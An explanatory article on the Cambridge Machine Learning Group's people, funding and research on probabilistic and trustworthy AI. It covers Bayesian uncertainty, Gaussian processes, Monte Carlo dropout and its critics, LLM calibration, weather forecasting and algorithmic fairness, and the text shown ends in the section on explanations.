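# The Cambridge Machine Learning Group and its research on probabilistic and trustworthy AI

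## The laboratory, its people and where they went

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group, in the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering, studies how computers learn from data. Its members describe themselves in the group's *About Us* as particularly strong in Bayesian methods, which treat learning as revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. Hernández Lobato (2025), in *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, counted about 40 researchers in the group. It forms the machine-learning half of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), whose other half studies the brain. Several members have also worked on what would make an AI system deserve trust, and they have reached rather different answers.

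### Brains and machines in one laboratory

According to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory*, CBL pairs the two fields because animals adapt to new circumstances far better than machines do. Its members build mathematical models of the nervous system, look for the principles by which brains learn, and hope to use those principles in more efficient machines. The lab's example, an old one by now, is that a computer can beat a grandmaster at chess but cannot guide a robot's hand over the pieces as deftly as a small child. It is harder to tell how much the brain research has contributed to the machine learning. The methods the group is best known for come mostly from statistics.

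The people who came to Cambridge in those years already knew both fields, and some knew each other. Daniel Wolpert, a neuroscientist who studies movement, had been a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Jordan's group at MIT and became a professor of engineering at Cambridge in 2005, according to the Wolpert Lab's *Daniel Wolpert*. Zoubin Ghahramani had written his doctorate under Jordan on how the brain combines movement with the senses. The three men published a paper on that subject in *Science* in 1995. Ghahramani moved to Cambridge in January 2006 from the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. He said he wanted to "help establish Cambridge as a world leader" in machine learning, Bayesian statistics and cognitive systems, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Dr Zoubin Ghahramani joins the Department*.

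Carl Rasmussen arrived in 2007. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) records in *Professor Carl Edward Rasmussen* that he had taken his doctorate in Toronto with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with whom Ghahramani had also worked, and had then spent time at the Gatsby Unit and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Máté Lengyel, who works on learning and memory in the brain, had also been a Gatsby postdoc, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Máté Lengyel*. A good part of the lab had therefore worked at the Gatsby Unit in London, where people already studied brains and learning algorithms together.

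Wolpert left for Columbia University in 2018. In August 2026 the Computational and Biological Learning Lab listed eleven research groups, under Yashar Ahmadian, John Dudley, Hong Ge, Ghahramani, Guillaume Hennequin, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Lengyel, Flavia Mancini, Rasmussen, Richard Turner and Adrian Weller. Ahmadian, Hennequin, Lengyel and Mancini work on the brain. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Former Students and Postdocs* lists Turner and Hernández-Lobato under Ghahramani.

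Ghahramani's name is still on the list, though he has spent most of the past decade in industry. In 2014 he co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence with Gary Marcus, Doug Bemis and Kenneth Stanley. Uber bought it in 2016 and built Uber AI Labs around it, and Ghahramani became Uber's chief scientist. According to a biography from those years on the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's site, he led Uber AI Labs and a Cambridge group of about 30 researchers at the same time. In 2020 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, and he ran it from 2021 until Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023. He is now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. He keeps his Cambridge chair but is on academic leave and takes no new students, according to a call for applicants in ResearchTweet's *Fully Funded PhD in Advanced Machine Learning at University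 of Cambridge*.

Rasmussen took over, apparently before Ghahramani went to Google. An old page of the Cambridge ELLIS Unit, the local branch of a European network of machine-learning laboratories, lists Rasmussen as head of both CBL and the Machine Learning Group, and Ghahramani as still at Uber. *Carl Edward Rasmussen*, his page on the lab's site, still described him as head of CBL in August 2026. He too had a second job in industry, as chief scientist of the Cambridge company PROWLER.io, later Secondmind.

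### Learning as a change of probabilities

The idea behind the machine-learning half is much older than the lab. Ghahramani (2015) explained it to scientists in other fields in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review for *Nature*. He describes learning as inferring which models could plausibly explain the data, and there are usually many. A learner that keeps only the best-fitting model loses the information about how closely the others fit, so Ghahramani proposes keeping them all and giving each a probability.

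It works in two steps. Write θ for one possible setting of a model's parameters and D for the data. The *prior*, P(θ), is the probability the learner gives that setting before seeing any data. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is how probable the data would be if that setting were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D)

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each setting after the data. Dividing by P(D) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict something new, the learner lets every setting make its own prediction and averages them, with the posterior as the weights:

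P(new | D) = ∫ P(new | θ) P(θ | D) dθ

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any toss. If the first two tosses are heads, the best-fitting value is θ = 1, and a learner that adopts it will predict heads with certainty on every later toss. Averaging over all values of θ, weighted by how probable each is after the two heads, gives the next head a probability of 3/4, because a coin with θ = 0.6 or 0.8 could easily have produced the same result.

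Suppose instead that two tosses gave one head and one tail, or that 200 tosses gave 100 of each. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is exactly 1/2 in both cases. But after two tosses there is a 95% probability that θ lies between 0.09 and 0.91, so the learner still knows almost nothing about the coin. After 200 tosses the range is 0.43 to 0.57. This uncertainty about θ is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Noise in the tossing itself causes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no number of further tosses will remove.

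If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 0.25 in both cases. That variance is the sum of an epistemic term, the variance of θ under the posterior, and an aleatoric term, the average of θ(1 − θ). These are 0.05 and 0.20 after two tosses, and about 0.001 and 0.249 after 200. A system that reports only "50%" gives its user no way to tell these cases apart, even though collecting more data before betting would be worthwhile in the first and a waste of time in the second.

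Ghahramani separates uncertainty from measurement noise, uncertainty about a model's parameters, and uncertainty about its structure, such as whether a straight line or a neural network is the right kind of model. He does not use the words epistemic and aleatoric, but noise is aleatoric in the sense above, and the other two are epistemic. The coin example leaves out structural uncertainty because it assumes that every toss has the same θ. If somebody swaps the coin after the hundredth toss, the posterior will keep narrowing around a number that may describe neither coin. Bayes' rule can also compare whole models, but only the ones somebody thought to include. Ghahramani concedes in a footnote that all predictions involve assumptions.

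His own example is a rare disease that affects about 1 person in 90,000. If a doctor knows only that a patient has a certain symptom, the probability of the disease is about 9 in 10,000, and if the doctor knows only that the patient carries a certain genetic marker, it is about 8 in 10,000. With both, the probability is 6%, which most doctors would want to follow up. That figure follows from the rules of probability, with no special rule for combining clues.

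One of his arguments that a machine's beliefs should obey the rules of probability is the Dutch book, which shows that an agent whose degrees of belief break those rules will accept a set of bets on which it is bound to lose money. This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because an agent that is sure, for no reason, that a coin has two heads is still consistent until the coin lands tails.

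For many models, nobody knows an efficient way to compute the integral exactly, so researchers approximate it, and much of the group's technical work has gone into better approximations. Ghahramani also acknowledged that deep neural networks were then setting records in speech and image recognition without overtly representing uncertainty about their own parameters. He set such recognition problems aside in favour of ones where a decision may depend on how uncertain the system is.

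He asks why the extra computation is worthwhile if, with enough data, the posterior of a fixed model shrinks to a point, as it nearly did for the coin. Part of his answer is that many large data sets are large collections of small ones. A hospital system may hold millions of records but little information about any one patient.

that answer convincing for medicine, and less so for speech or images, where he had already granted that networks without it were doing well.

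How much this work helps with trust depends on what one expects to go wrong. Ghahramani, Rasmussen and Turner have worked from the view that models should represent their own uncertainty, so that people know when not to rely on them. Weller has argued that systems should be fair, and open to the people they affect. David Krueger, who was at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024, holds that researchers should study how AI comes to pursue the wrong goal, while society restrains its development. Their interests overlapped, and in 2024 the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications* listed all five as current members, along with several of Krueger's students.

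### Students, partners and money

Many students enter through a master's course, the MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence. Dudley directs the course, and Turner is a former director. Rasmussen and Turner teach on it alongside specialists in speech and in human-computer interaction, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Academic Staff*. The group's own doctoral programme typically takes four years.

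A few doctoral students split their time between Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, under a scheme that began in 2014 and is advertised jointly by Rasmussen and the institute's Bernhard Schölkopf. According to the call in World Wide's *Engineering*, students have a supervisor in each place, take their first courses in Cambridge, and spend roughly three years at one site and one year at the other. They apply through both the European ELLIS programme and Cambridge's own, and the Cambridge Machine Learning Group notes that Cambridge grants the degree.

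The group's main link to the wider debate about AI and society has been the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for the centre, and Ghahramani became its deputy director (Cambridge Machine Learning Group, *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre*, 2016). Weller led its project on trust and transparency. The centre has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The group's connection to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, is looser and ran partly through Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded that centre and then led the Leverhulme one.

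The group and Microsoft Research Cambridge jointly ran Machine Learning for Tomorrow, a programme that hired three postdoctoral researchers to make AI systems more robust and easier to deploy in healthcare, productivity software and games, according to C2D3's *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)*. Turner has also been a visiting researcher at Microsoft.

Public money came mainly from the British Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which was already paying for postdocs in 2007. Ghahramani's funders also included DARPA, the American defence research agency, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google. Google gave him $750,000 in 2013 for the Automatic Statistician, a program that finds trends and cycles in a series of measurements and describes them in plain English. Turner, who leads the Cambridge part of EPSRC's Probabilistic AI Hub, states on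 his own page, *Rich Turner*, that he has been an investigator on grants worth over £30 million. His funders also include Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the Cambridge ELLIS Unit's page *Richard E. Turner*.

### Where they went

Some of those companies later employed many of the people whose research they had supported. In July 2026 the Cambridge Machine Learning Group listed 109 former members. Seventeen of them were at Google DeepMind (one as a student researcher), five at Microsoft Research, three at Meta, three at Apple and two at OpenAI. About 45 were at universities or academic research institutes. The DeepMind figure includes people who had joined Google Brain before the two merged in 2023. It is also weak evidence that the lab influenced where people chose to work, because Google was hiring from strong machine-learning groups everywhere.

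Only two of the 109 entries clearly name a safety organisation or team. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is listed as a research scientist at FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is listed as head of preparedness at OpenAI, responsible for tracking whether its models are becoming able to cause severe harm. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, so his entry is probably out of date.

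Job titles don't show all of this work, though. Yarin Gal is listed as an associate professor at Oxford. He and Ghahramani developed Monte Carlo dropout, a way of getting uncertainty estimates from an ordinary neural network, and in 2023 the British government made him research director of its Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Nitarshan Rajkumar, whose entry gives no destination, helped set up the institute while he was an adviser to the technology secretary. David Duvenaud is listed as a professor in Toronto, but he also spent a long sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led a team that designed tests for misaligned behaviour.

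Among other former members, Shakir Mohamed is a research director at Google DeepMind, and Creighton Heaukulani is a deputy director at a Singaporean public body that works on healthcare reform. The group's list still shows Umang Bhatt, who wrote his doctorate under Weller, at New York University, but he has since returned to Cambridge as an assistant professor at the Institute for Technology and Humanity. He studies when people can trust AI in settings such as medicine and national security, and he and Weller are about to supervise a doctoral student together.

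## The case for models that know what they do not know

A system that can tell when it is unsure can pass a hard case to a person, ask for more data, or choose a cautious action. This is attractive because nobody has to list in advance everything that might go wrong. A car's designers cannot foresee every object that will turn up on a road, but the car can slow down for unfamiliar ones if its vision system reports high uncertainty about anything unlike its training data. Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal and colleagues, including Weller, argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that each part of a car's software should pass on its uncertainty along with its output, so that an early mistake doesn't lead to a confident decision.

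All of this depends on having a measure of uncertainty that goes up when the system is out of its depth.

### Gaussian processes

The clearest example of such a measure is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Christopher Williams wrote a standard textbook on it. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. With this kernel, the function has almost the same value at neighbouring inputs, and its values at inputs three units apart are almost unrelated.

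With this kernel, the variance is 1 everywhere before any data arrive. After one observation with a noise variance of 0.01, the variance of the function at distance d from it is

1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01

The predictive variance is about 0.01 at the observation, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and 1.00 at a distance of 3, where the observation barely reduces it. If the observed value is 2, the predictions at these points are 1.98, 1.20 and 0.02. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean of 0 and the variance returns to its prior value.

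If the kernel stays fixed, the variance of a Gaussian process's predictions does not depend on the observed values, so an observation of 200 would give the same variance as an observation of 2. In practice, programs usually fit the distance scale and the noise level to the data, so surprising values do have some effect on the variance, but a Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel can still make wrong predictions with low variance.

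### Learning from very little data

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, showed how useful this kind of uncertainty can be. Their method, PILCO, learns to control a machine from scratch. One test was the cart-pole task, in which a cart on a track has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it there.

PILCO begins by applying random forces and recording what happens. It fits a Gaussian process to this data, with the current state and action as the input and the change in state as the output. To judge a controller, it predicts the next state as a bell curve, uses the whole curve to predict the state after that, and repeats this until the end of the task. It adjusts the controller to lower the expected penalty, tries it on the machine, then refits the model with the new data and repeats the process. On a real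 cart-pole, PILCO needed 17.5 seconds of experience to learn the task.

In a simulated version, PILCO succeeded 94.52% of the time. When the researchers kept the Gaussian process's average predictions but discarded its uncertainty about the dynamics, the success rate was 0%. Random forces almost never bring the pendulum near the top, so the program at first has no data about what happens there. A single best-fitting function can only extrapolate, and because each prediction is based on the previous one, its predictions are arbitrary after a few steps.

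That 0% is probably partly due to PILCO's particular design. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) tested the same task separately, and PILCO needed about 16 seconds while a rival method, Black-DROPS, needed about 20. Versions of Black-DROPS that ignored uncertainty learned less efficiently and failed more often, a much milder effect. PILCO also needs a lot of computation, and it was the slowest of the four methods compared in *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014). The extra computation is worthwhile if experiments wear out a robot and computer time is cheap.

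Whether an uncertain system acts cautiously depends on what its designers penalise, as PILCO shows. Its cost function levels off far from the target, so when the predicted outcome is far away, an uncertain prediction has a lower expected cost than a certain one because it includes some chance of ending up closer. PILCO therefore explores early in training without being explicitly programmed to. When the researchers added a penalty for hitting obstacles, the same uncertainty kept the robot well clear of them, and it never hit one, even during training.

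Uncertainty can also guide which data to ask for. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, all worked at CBL, and one of them was Lengyel, from the brain half of the lab. They considered a learner that has many unlabelled examples and can pay to have a few labelled. It should pick the example x with the highest score

H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]]

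where y is the unknown label and H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no label runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for even odds. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average entropy of the predictions that the individual parameter settings θ make, weighted by the posterior.

Suppose the averaged prediction is 50% for two examples. For one, every plausible setting gives 50%, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0 and a label would not help distinguish between the settings. For the other, half the settings give 99% and half give 1%. Each setting's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The method selects examples on which the plausible settings disagree, which is why it is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

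On average, every other method that Houlsby and colleagues tried needed more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy. The closest, an earlier method that Ghahramani had co-developed, needed a median of only 1.4 more labels, though it took much more computation and used the test inputs. BALD's advantage was clearest on an artificial data set with a patch of pure noise. A method that chose the points with the least certain predictions did badly there because it did not distinguish noise in the data from the model's lack of knowledge.

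Hernández-Lobato works on a related idea, *Bayesian optimisation*. The program searches for the best design, such as a new molecule, and uses its uncertainty to choose which expensive experiment to run next.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Exact Gaussian processes need much more computation as data accumulate, because the calculation involves every pair of observations. PILCO switched to an approximation after 300 data points. Neural networks can handle far more data, but an ordinary one has a single value for each weight, so it has no posterior. People often mistake a classifier's output probabilities for a measure of the model's confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) sketches a case in which a network gives a class a probability of 1 for an input far from all its training data.

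A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. To approximate its posterior, researchers often use *variational inference*. They choose a simple family of distributions and look for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior. In practice they minimise

−E_q[log P(D | ω)] + KL(q ‖ P(ω))

where ω stands for all the weights. The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when q stays close to the prior. A common choice of family, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent bell curve, which doubles the number of parameters.

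Gal and Ghahramani argued that many people were already doing something like this without realising it, by using dropout, a popular technique for stopping a network from memorising its training data. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example. Each selection, or mask, sets some columns of the weight matrices to zero, so the masks together define a distribution q over weights.

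Ordinary dropout training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximately minimises the variational expression above. The error under one random mask per example estimates the first term, and the penalty stands in for the second. The model behind the posterior is a deep Gaussian process, which is several Gaussian processes stacked in layers. The match is looser than it may sound. Later critics say that dropout's training objective is not strictly variational, citing a 2018 paper that Ghahramani co-wrote.

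Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. In *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with a new random dropout mask each time. If four runs give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2, the prediction is their mean, 2.1. Their variance is 0.05, and adding a noise variance of 0.01 gives a total of 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 0.24. The variance between runs is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, and the noise variance aleatoric uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, which probably explains much of the method's popularity. Gal and Ghahramani suggested using it in a post office machine that passes uncertain postcodes to a person.

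### The gap between the data

Some of the most damaging criticism came from the same lab. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Burt and colleagues, including Yingzhen Li and Turner, studied what happens to a model's uncertainty in a gap between two groups of data points. A Gaussian process becomes more uncertain there, as one would hope. With the kernel above and observations at −2 and 2, its variance is 0.01 at each observation and 0.96 halfway between them.

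They proved that Monte Carlo dropout cannot do this in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, as long as dropout leaves the network's inputs alone. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b

where each aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input. Because dropout leaves the inputs alone, the aᵢ are fixed, and only the output weights wᵢ vary from run to run. They vary independently, so their variances add up:

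Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is also convex. Between two points, a convex curve never rises above the higher of its ends. If the variance is 0.01 at both observations, it cannot exceed 0.01 anywhere between them, regardless of the prior or the quality of the training. The approximation causes this limit. When Foong and colleagues sampled from the network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate method, the variance did rise in the gap.

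The impossibility disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely at the same time, with either dropout or mean-field distributions. In the mean-field proof, one hidden unit represents the mean and another represents the size of the uncertainty, which a random output weight turns into spread. But training didn't find such solutions. In their tests, both methods were often about ten times too confident between the clusters of data, and adding layers didn't fix this. Even when they started from a good solution, further training destroyed it, so the training objective seems to be part of the problem.

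This can make active learning work worse than labelling points at random. On a data set about ship engines, Foong and colleagues let each method choose 50 points to label, always taking the one with the highest predicted variance. A Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04, against 0.12 with random choices. A dropout network with one hidden layer reached 0.69, against 0.22 with random choices. With three hidden layers, it did slightly better than with random choices, at 0.38 against 0.43. They had picked this data set because they had seen such methods fail on it, so these figures are not typical.

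Sebastian Farquhar, Gal's former doctoral student at Oxford, is more hopeful about approximations of this kind. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued that the mean-field approximation is no longer a severe restriction once a network is deep, because simple distributions over the weights of several layers can combine into complicated distributions over outputs. In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) answered Foong and colleagues directly. He trained a three-layer mean-field network whose uncertainty did rise in a gap in the data, though by less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. He also pointed out that their largest experiment had only 55 training points, and that their bound for mean-field networks becomes extremely loose when there are many inputs. These are fair points, but they don't vindicate dropout,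 because its convexity in one-hidden-layer networks holds for any number of inputs.

A newer test also went against dropout. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a wavy curve from 15, 50 and 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with properly sampled weights both became less certain in the gap and beyond the edges of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed roughly constant across the whole range, even with 150 points. The convexity proof does not cover this network, which had two hidden layers, so training may have missed a better solution. The researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects the method altogether. On this evidence, a wide spread is a reason to recheck a prediction, but a narrow one is poor evidence that the network has seen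 anything similar.

Djupskås and colleagues did see uncertainty widen as expected when they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points. This is an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The models tend to agree where data constrain them and disagree elsewhere. The drawback is the computation needed to train every model.

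### Large language models

Language models add a further difficulty because they assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and one answer can have many wordings. If a model splits the probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each looks doubtful even when the model has the diagnosis right.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, including Bhatt and Weller, tried to estimate the probability that a model's whole answer is correct. Asking models how confident they were gave poor *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence did not match how often they were right. The researchers then marked a model's answers right or wrong and trained a small add-on to predict the mark. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat the simpler methods. In one comparison, averaged over six models, confidence and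 accuracy differed by about 11 percentage points, and a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The models were versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, so those results are weak evidence about current systems. It is also debatable whether the models had learned anything about themselves. Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was. An estimator that saw wrong answers in place of the real ones during training still did surprisingly well, presumably by learning which topics tend to produce wrong answers. This may be good enough for a user with ordinary questions, but the method needs a person or another model that can mark the answers, and that is hardest to arrange for the questions where a warning would be most useful.

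Another possibility is to sample from the posterior properly. This used to take 10 or 100 times as much computation as ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the training that finds its starting point, and that it often gives better predictions than ensembles do. But most uses so far involve networks with millions of parameters. Their one language-model example sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in a version of Llama 3. It was better than ordinary fine-tuning at detecting unfamiliar text (scoring 0.95 against 0.80) but slightly worse at predicting English. This is encouraging, but still far from sampling all the weights of a leading model.

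Even a good sampler or ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this by comparing the average loss of separate models with the loss of their combined prediction. Loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next, and even a perfect predictor would have some. Suppose the models average 0.30 above that minimum and their combined prediction is 0.24 above it. Disagreement among the models accounts for 0.06, and the ensemble cannot detect the other 0.24. As with the unsuitable kernel, the models' agreement proves little if none of them is right.

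Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For the Qwen models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a growing share of the total as models grow, though the size of that share depends on an estimate of the floor, which nobody can observe directly. Ensembles that take less compute to train do worse. Members that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and members that differ only in small add-ons to the same network lose more.

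### From scattered observations to a weather forecast

Weather forecasting suits the lab's methods better than language does, because the quantities are numbers and forecasts can be checked within days. Turner's group has worked on *neural processes*, which use a neural network to do much the same job as a Gaussian process. Given observations at any set of places, a neural process predicts the value at any other place. A Gaussian process does this using a kernel that someone has chosen, whereas a neural process learns how to do it by training on many data sets, predicting some of the observations in each from the others. It can then handle a new data set without retraining, even if the measurements are scattered or incomplete.

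*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) describes Aardvark Weather, a forecasting system built on this principle. Turner was a senior author. Conventional forecasting combines observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, then solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer. Aardvark replaces this whole process with three neural networks. The first turns readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a map of the atmosphere on a global grid. The second predicts the map 24 hours later, then uses its own output to predict each further day. The third turns the maps into forecasts of temperature and wind at particular weather stations.

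Vaughan and colleagues trained Aardvark on data from before 2018 and tested it on data from 2018 against two leading operational systems, the American GFS and the European HRES. They compared root mean squared error, which measures the accuracy of single best guesses but not whether a system can identify its less reliable forecasts. For near-ground temperature and sea-level pressure, Aardvark beat GFS at every forecast range and came close to HRES at longer ranges. For near-ground wind, it roughly matched GFS for the first four days, then beat it, and beat HRES from the seventh day.

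It was weaker higher in the atmosphere, where there are fewer observations. On one standard measure of pressure patterns about five kilometres up, both operational systems beat it for the first eight days. Its long-range maps also lose fine detail, a common result of training a network to keep its average error low.

Aardvark used about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems and roughly a thousandth of the computing. Its developers hope this will let countries without supercomputers make their own forecasts.

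## The case for fairness, transparency and human judgement

When a bank turns down a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and the applicant often can't see why the bank refused. Adrian Weller, Umang Bhatt and their colleagues at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have worked on cases like this. They believe a system deserves trust only if the people who use it and the people it affects can check how it treats them.

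In July 2026 Weller gave his posts as director of research in machine learning at Cambridge, head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Turing Institute, and programme director for trust and society at the Leverhulme Centre, and the University of Cambridge lists the same posts. He also holds a Turing AI Fellowship in trustworthy machine learning and previously worked in finance. His research extends beyond fairness, transparency and human judgement. He co-wrote the paper on Performers, a version of the transformer (the kind of network behind language models) in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. He has also attended several AI safety workshops run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and has written with Krueger on AI agents and on removing learned information from models.

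### What counts as fair

Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. A bank that predicts repayment perfectly lends to exactly those 70 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to, but the bank lends to 50% of group A and only 20% of group B.

Suppose a regulator demands equal lending rates and the bank settles on 35% for both groups. It must refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid, and lend to 15 people in group B who will default, which makes 30 wrong decisions out of 200. This policy also treats good payers unequally, since 70% of those in group A get a loan, compared with all of those in group B. The bank could equalise both the overall lending rate and the rate for good payers by lending to half of each group, but then 30 of its loans to group B would go to people who default.

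Accuracy doesn't help to choose the common rate, because every rate from 20% to 50% produces the same 30 mistakes. Somebody has to decide what obligations the bank has, and to whom. Equal rates look more attractive if group B repays less often because of past discrimination, for instance in pay. But a loan that someone cannot repay may harm the borrower as well as the bank.

Weller helped to develop definitions that cost less accuracy. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, started from two common requirements. *Treatment parity* forbids a decision rule from using group membership. *Impact parity* requires every group to get good outcomes at the same rate. They relaxed treatment parity with an idea from economics, envy-freeness, which holds when nobody would rather have someone else's share. Write B_z(θ) for the fraction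 of group z that gets a good outcome under rule θ. If each group z has its own rule θ_z, *preferred treatment* requires

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for every other group z′

so no group would get more loans under another group's rule. A bank with a single rule for everybody passes automatically. To relax impact parity, they drew instead on the theory of bargaining, in which neither side accepts less than it would get without a deal. *Preferred impact* requires

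B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ_parity) for every group z

where θ_parity is some rule with equal rates. If that rule lends to 35% of each group, the bank in the example may lend to 50% of group A and 35% of group B. It then makes 15 mistakes instead of 30, and refuses nobody who would repay. The protection is only as good as the benchmark, though. If the equal-rates rule lends to 20% of each group, the perfect predictor passes as it stands and group B gains nothing.

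On artificial data, the parity rule of Zafar and colleagues was right 57% of the time, their preferred-impact rule 76%, and a rule with no fairness constraint 87%. Their preferred-treatment rule also reached 87%, but it gave one group good outcomes 20% of the time and the other 84%, so a group can be free of envy in this sense and still do very badly. On real data about reoffending, income and police stops, either condition alone reduced accuracy less than parity did. Imposing both was slightly less accurate than parity on the income data.

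Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the better goal. Their definitions apply to whole groups, so a rule that a group prefers may leave some of its members worse off. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) points out that guarantees for the average member can allow blatant unfairness to individuals, or even to large subgroups.

### What people think it fair to use

All of these definitions compare outcomes, but people also care about what information a system uses. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit further crimes. The researchers told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, used such a program in bail decisions, and asked how fair it was to use each of ten inputs.

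Among the 196 respondents from an online work platform, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. But 71% thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school, 67% the criminal records of family and friends, and 64% the safety of the neighbourhood. Five of the ten inputs drew objections from more than half of these respondents. Neither race nor sex was among the ten, so a check for direct use of those would have missed all these objections. The other 380 respondents, who were more representative of the American population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less.

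The respondents also rated each input on eight properties, such as whether it is relevant, whether it is private, whether people can choose it, and whether it makes someone more likely to breach bail. From these ratings, a single simple formula correctly predicted whether a respondent would call the input fair about 88% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mostly about the facts, especially what causes what.

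That would be good news, because evidence can settle some factual disputes. But the influence could run the other way, if people who dislike an input then call it irrelevant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a separate group, which they never asked about fairness, rated the properties in almost the same way. This is somewhat reassuring, though people can have a view about fairness before anyone asks for it. It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the United States, where 23 of the 39 studies in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) took place.

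### Who gets the explanations

An applicant could challenge a refusal more easily with an explanation of it. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as $5,000 more income. Other methods score how much each input contributed. The Shapley value, a popular score of this kind, is the average amount an input adds across every order in which the inputs could be added. If income alone raises a credit score by 10 points, age alone by 4, and both together by 20, then income adds 10 when it comes first and 16 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 13, and the value for age is 7.

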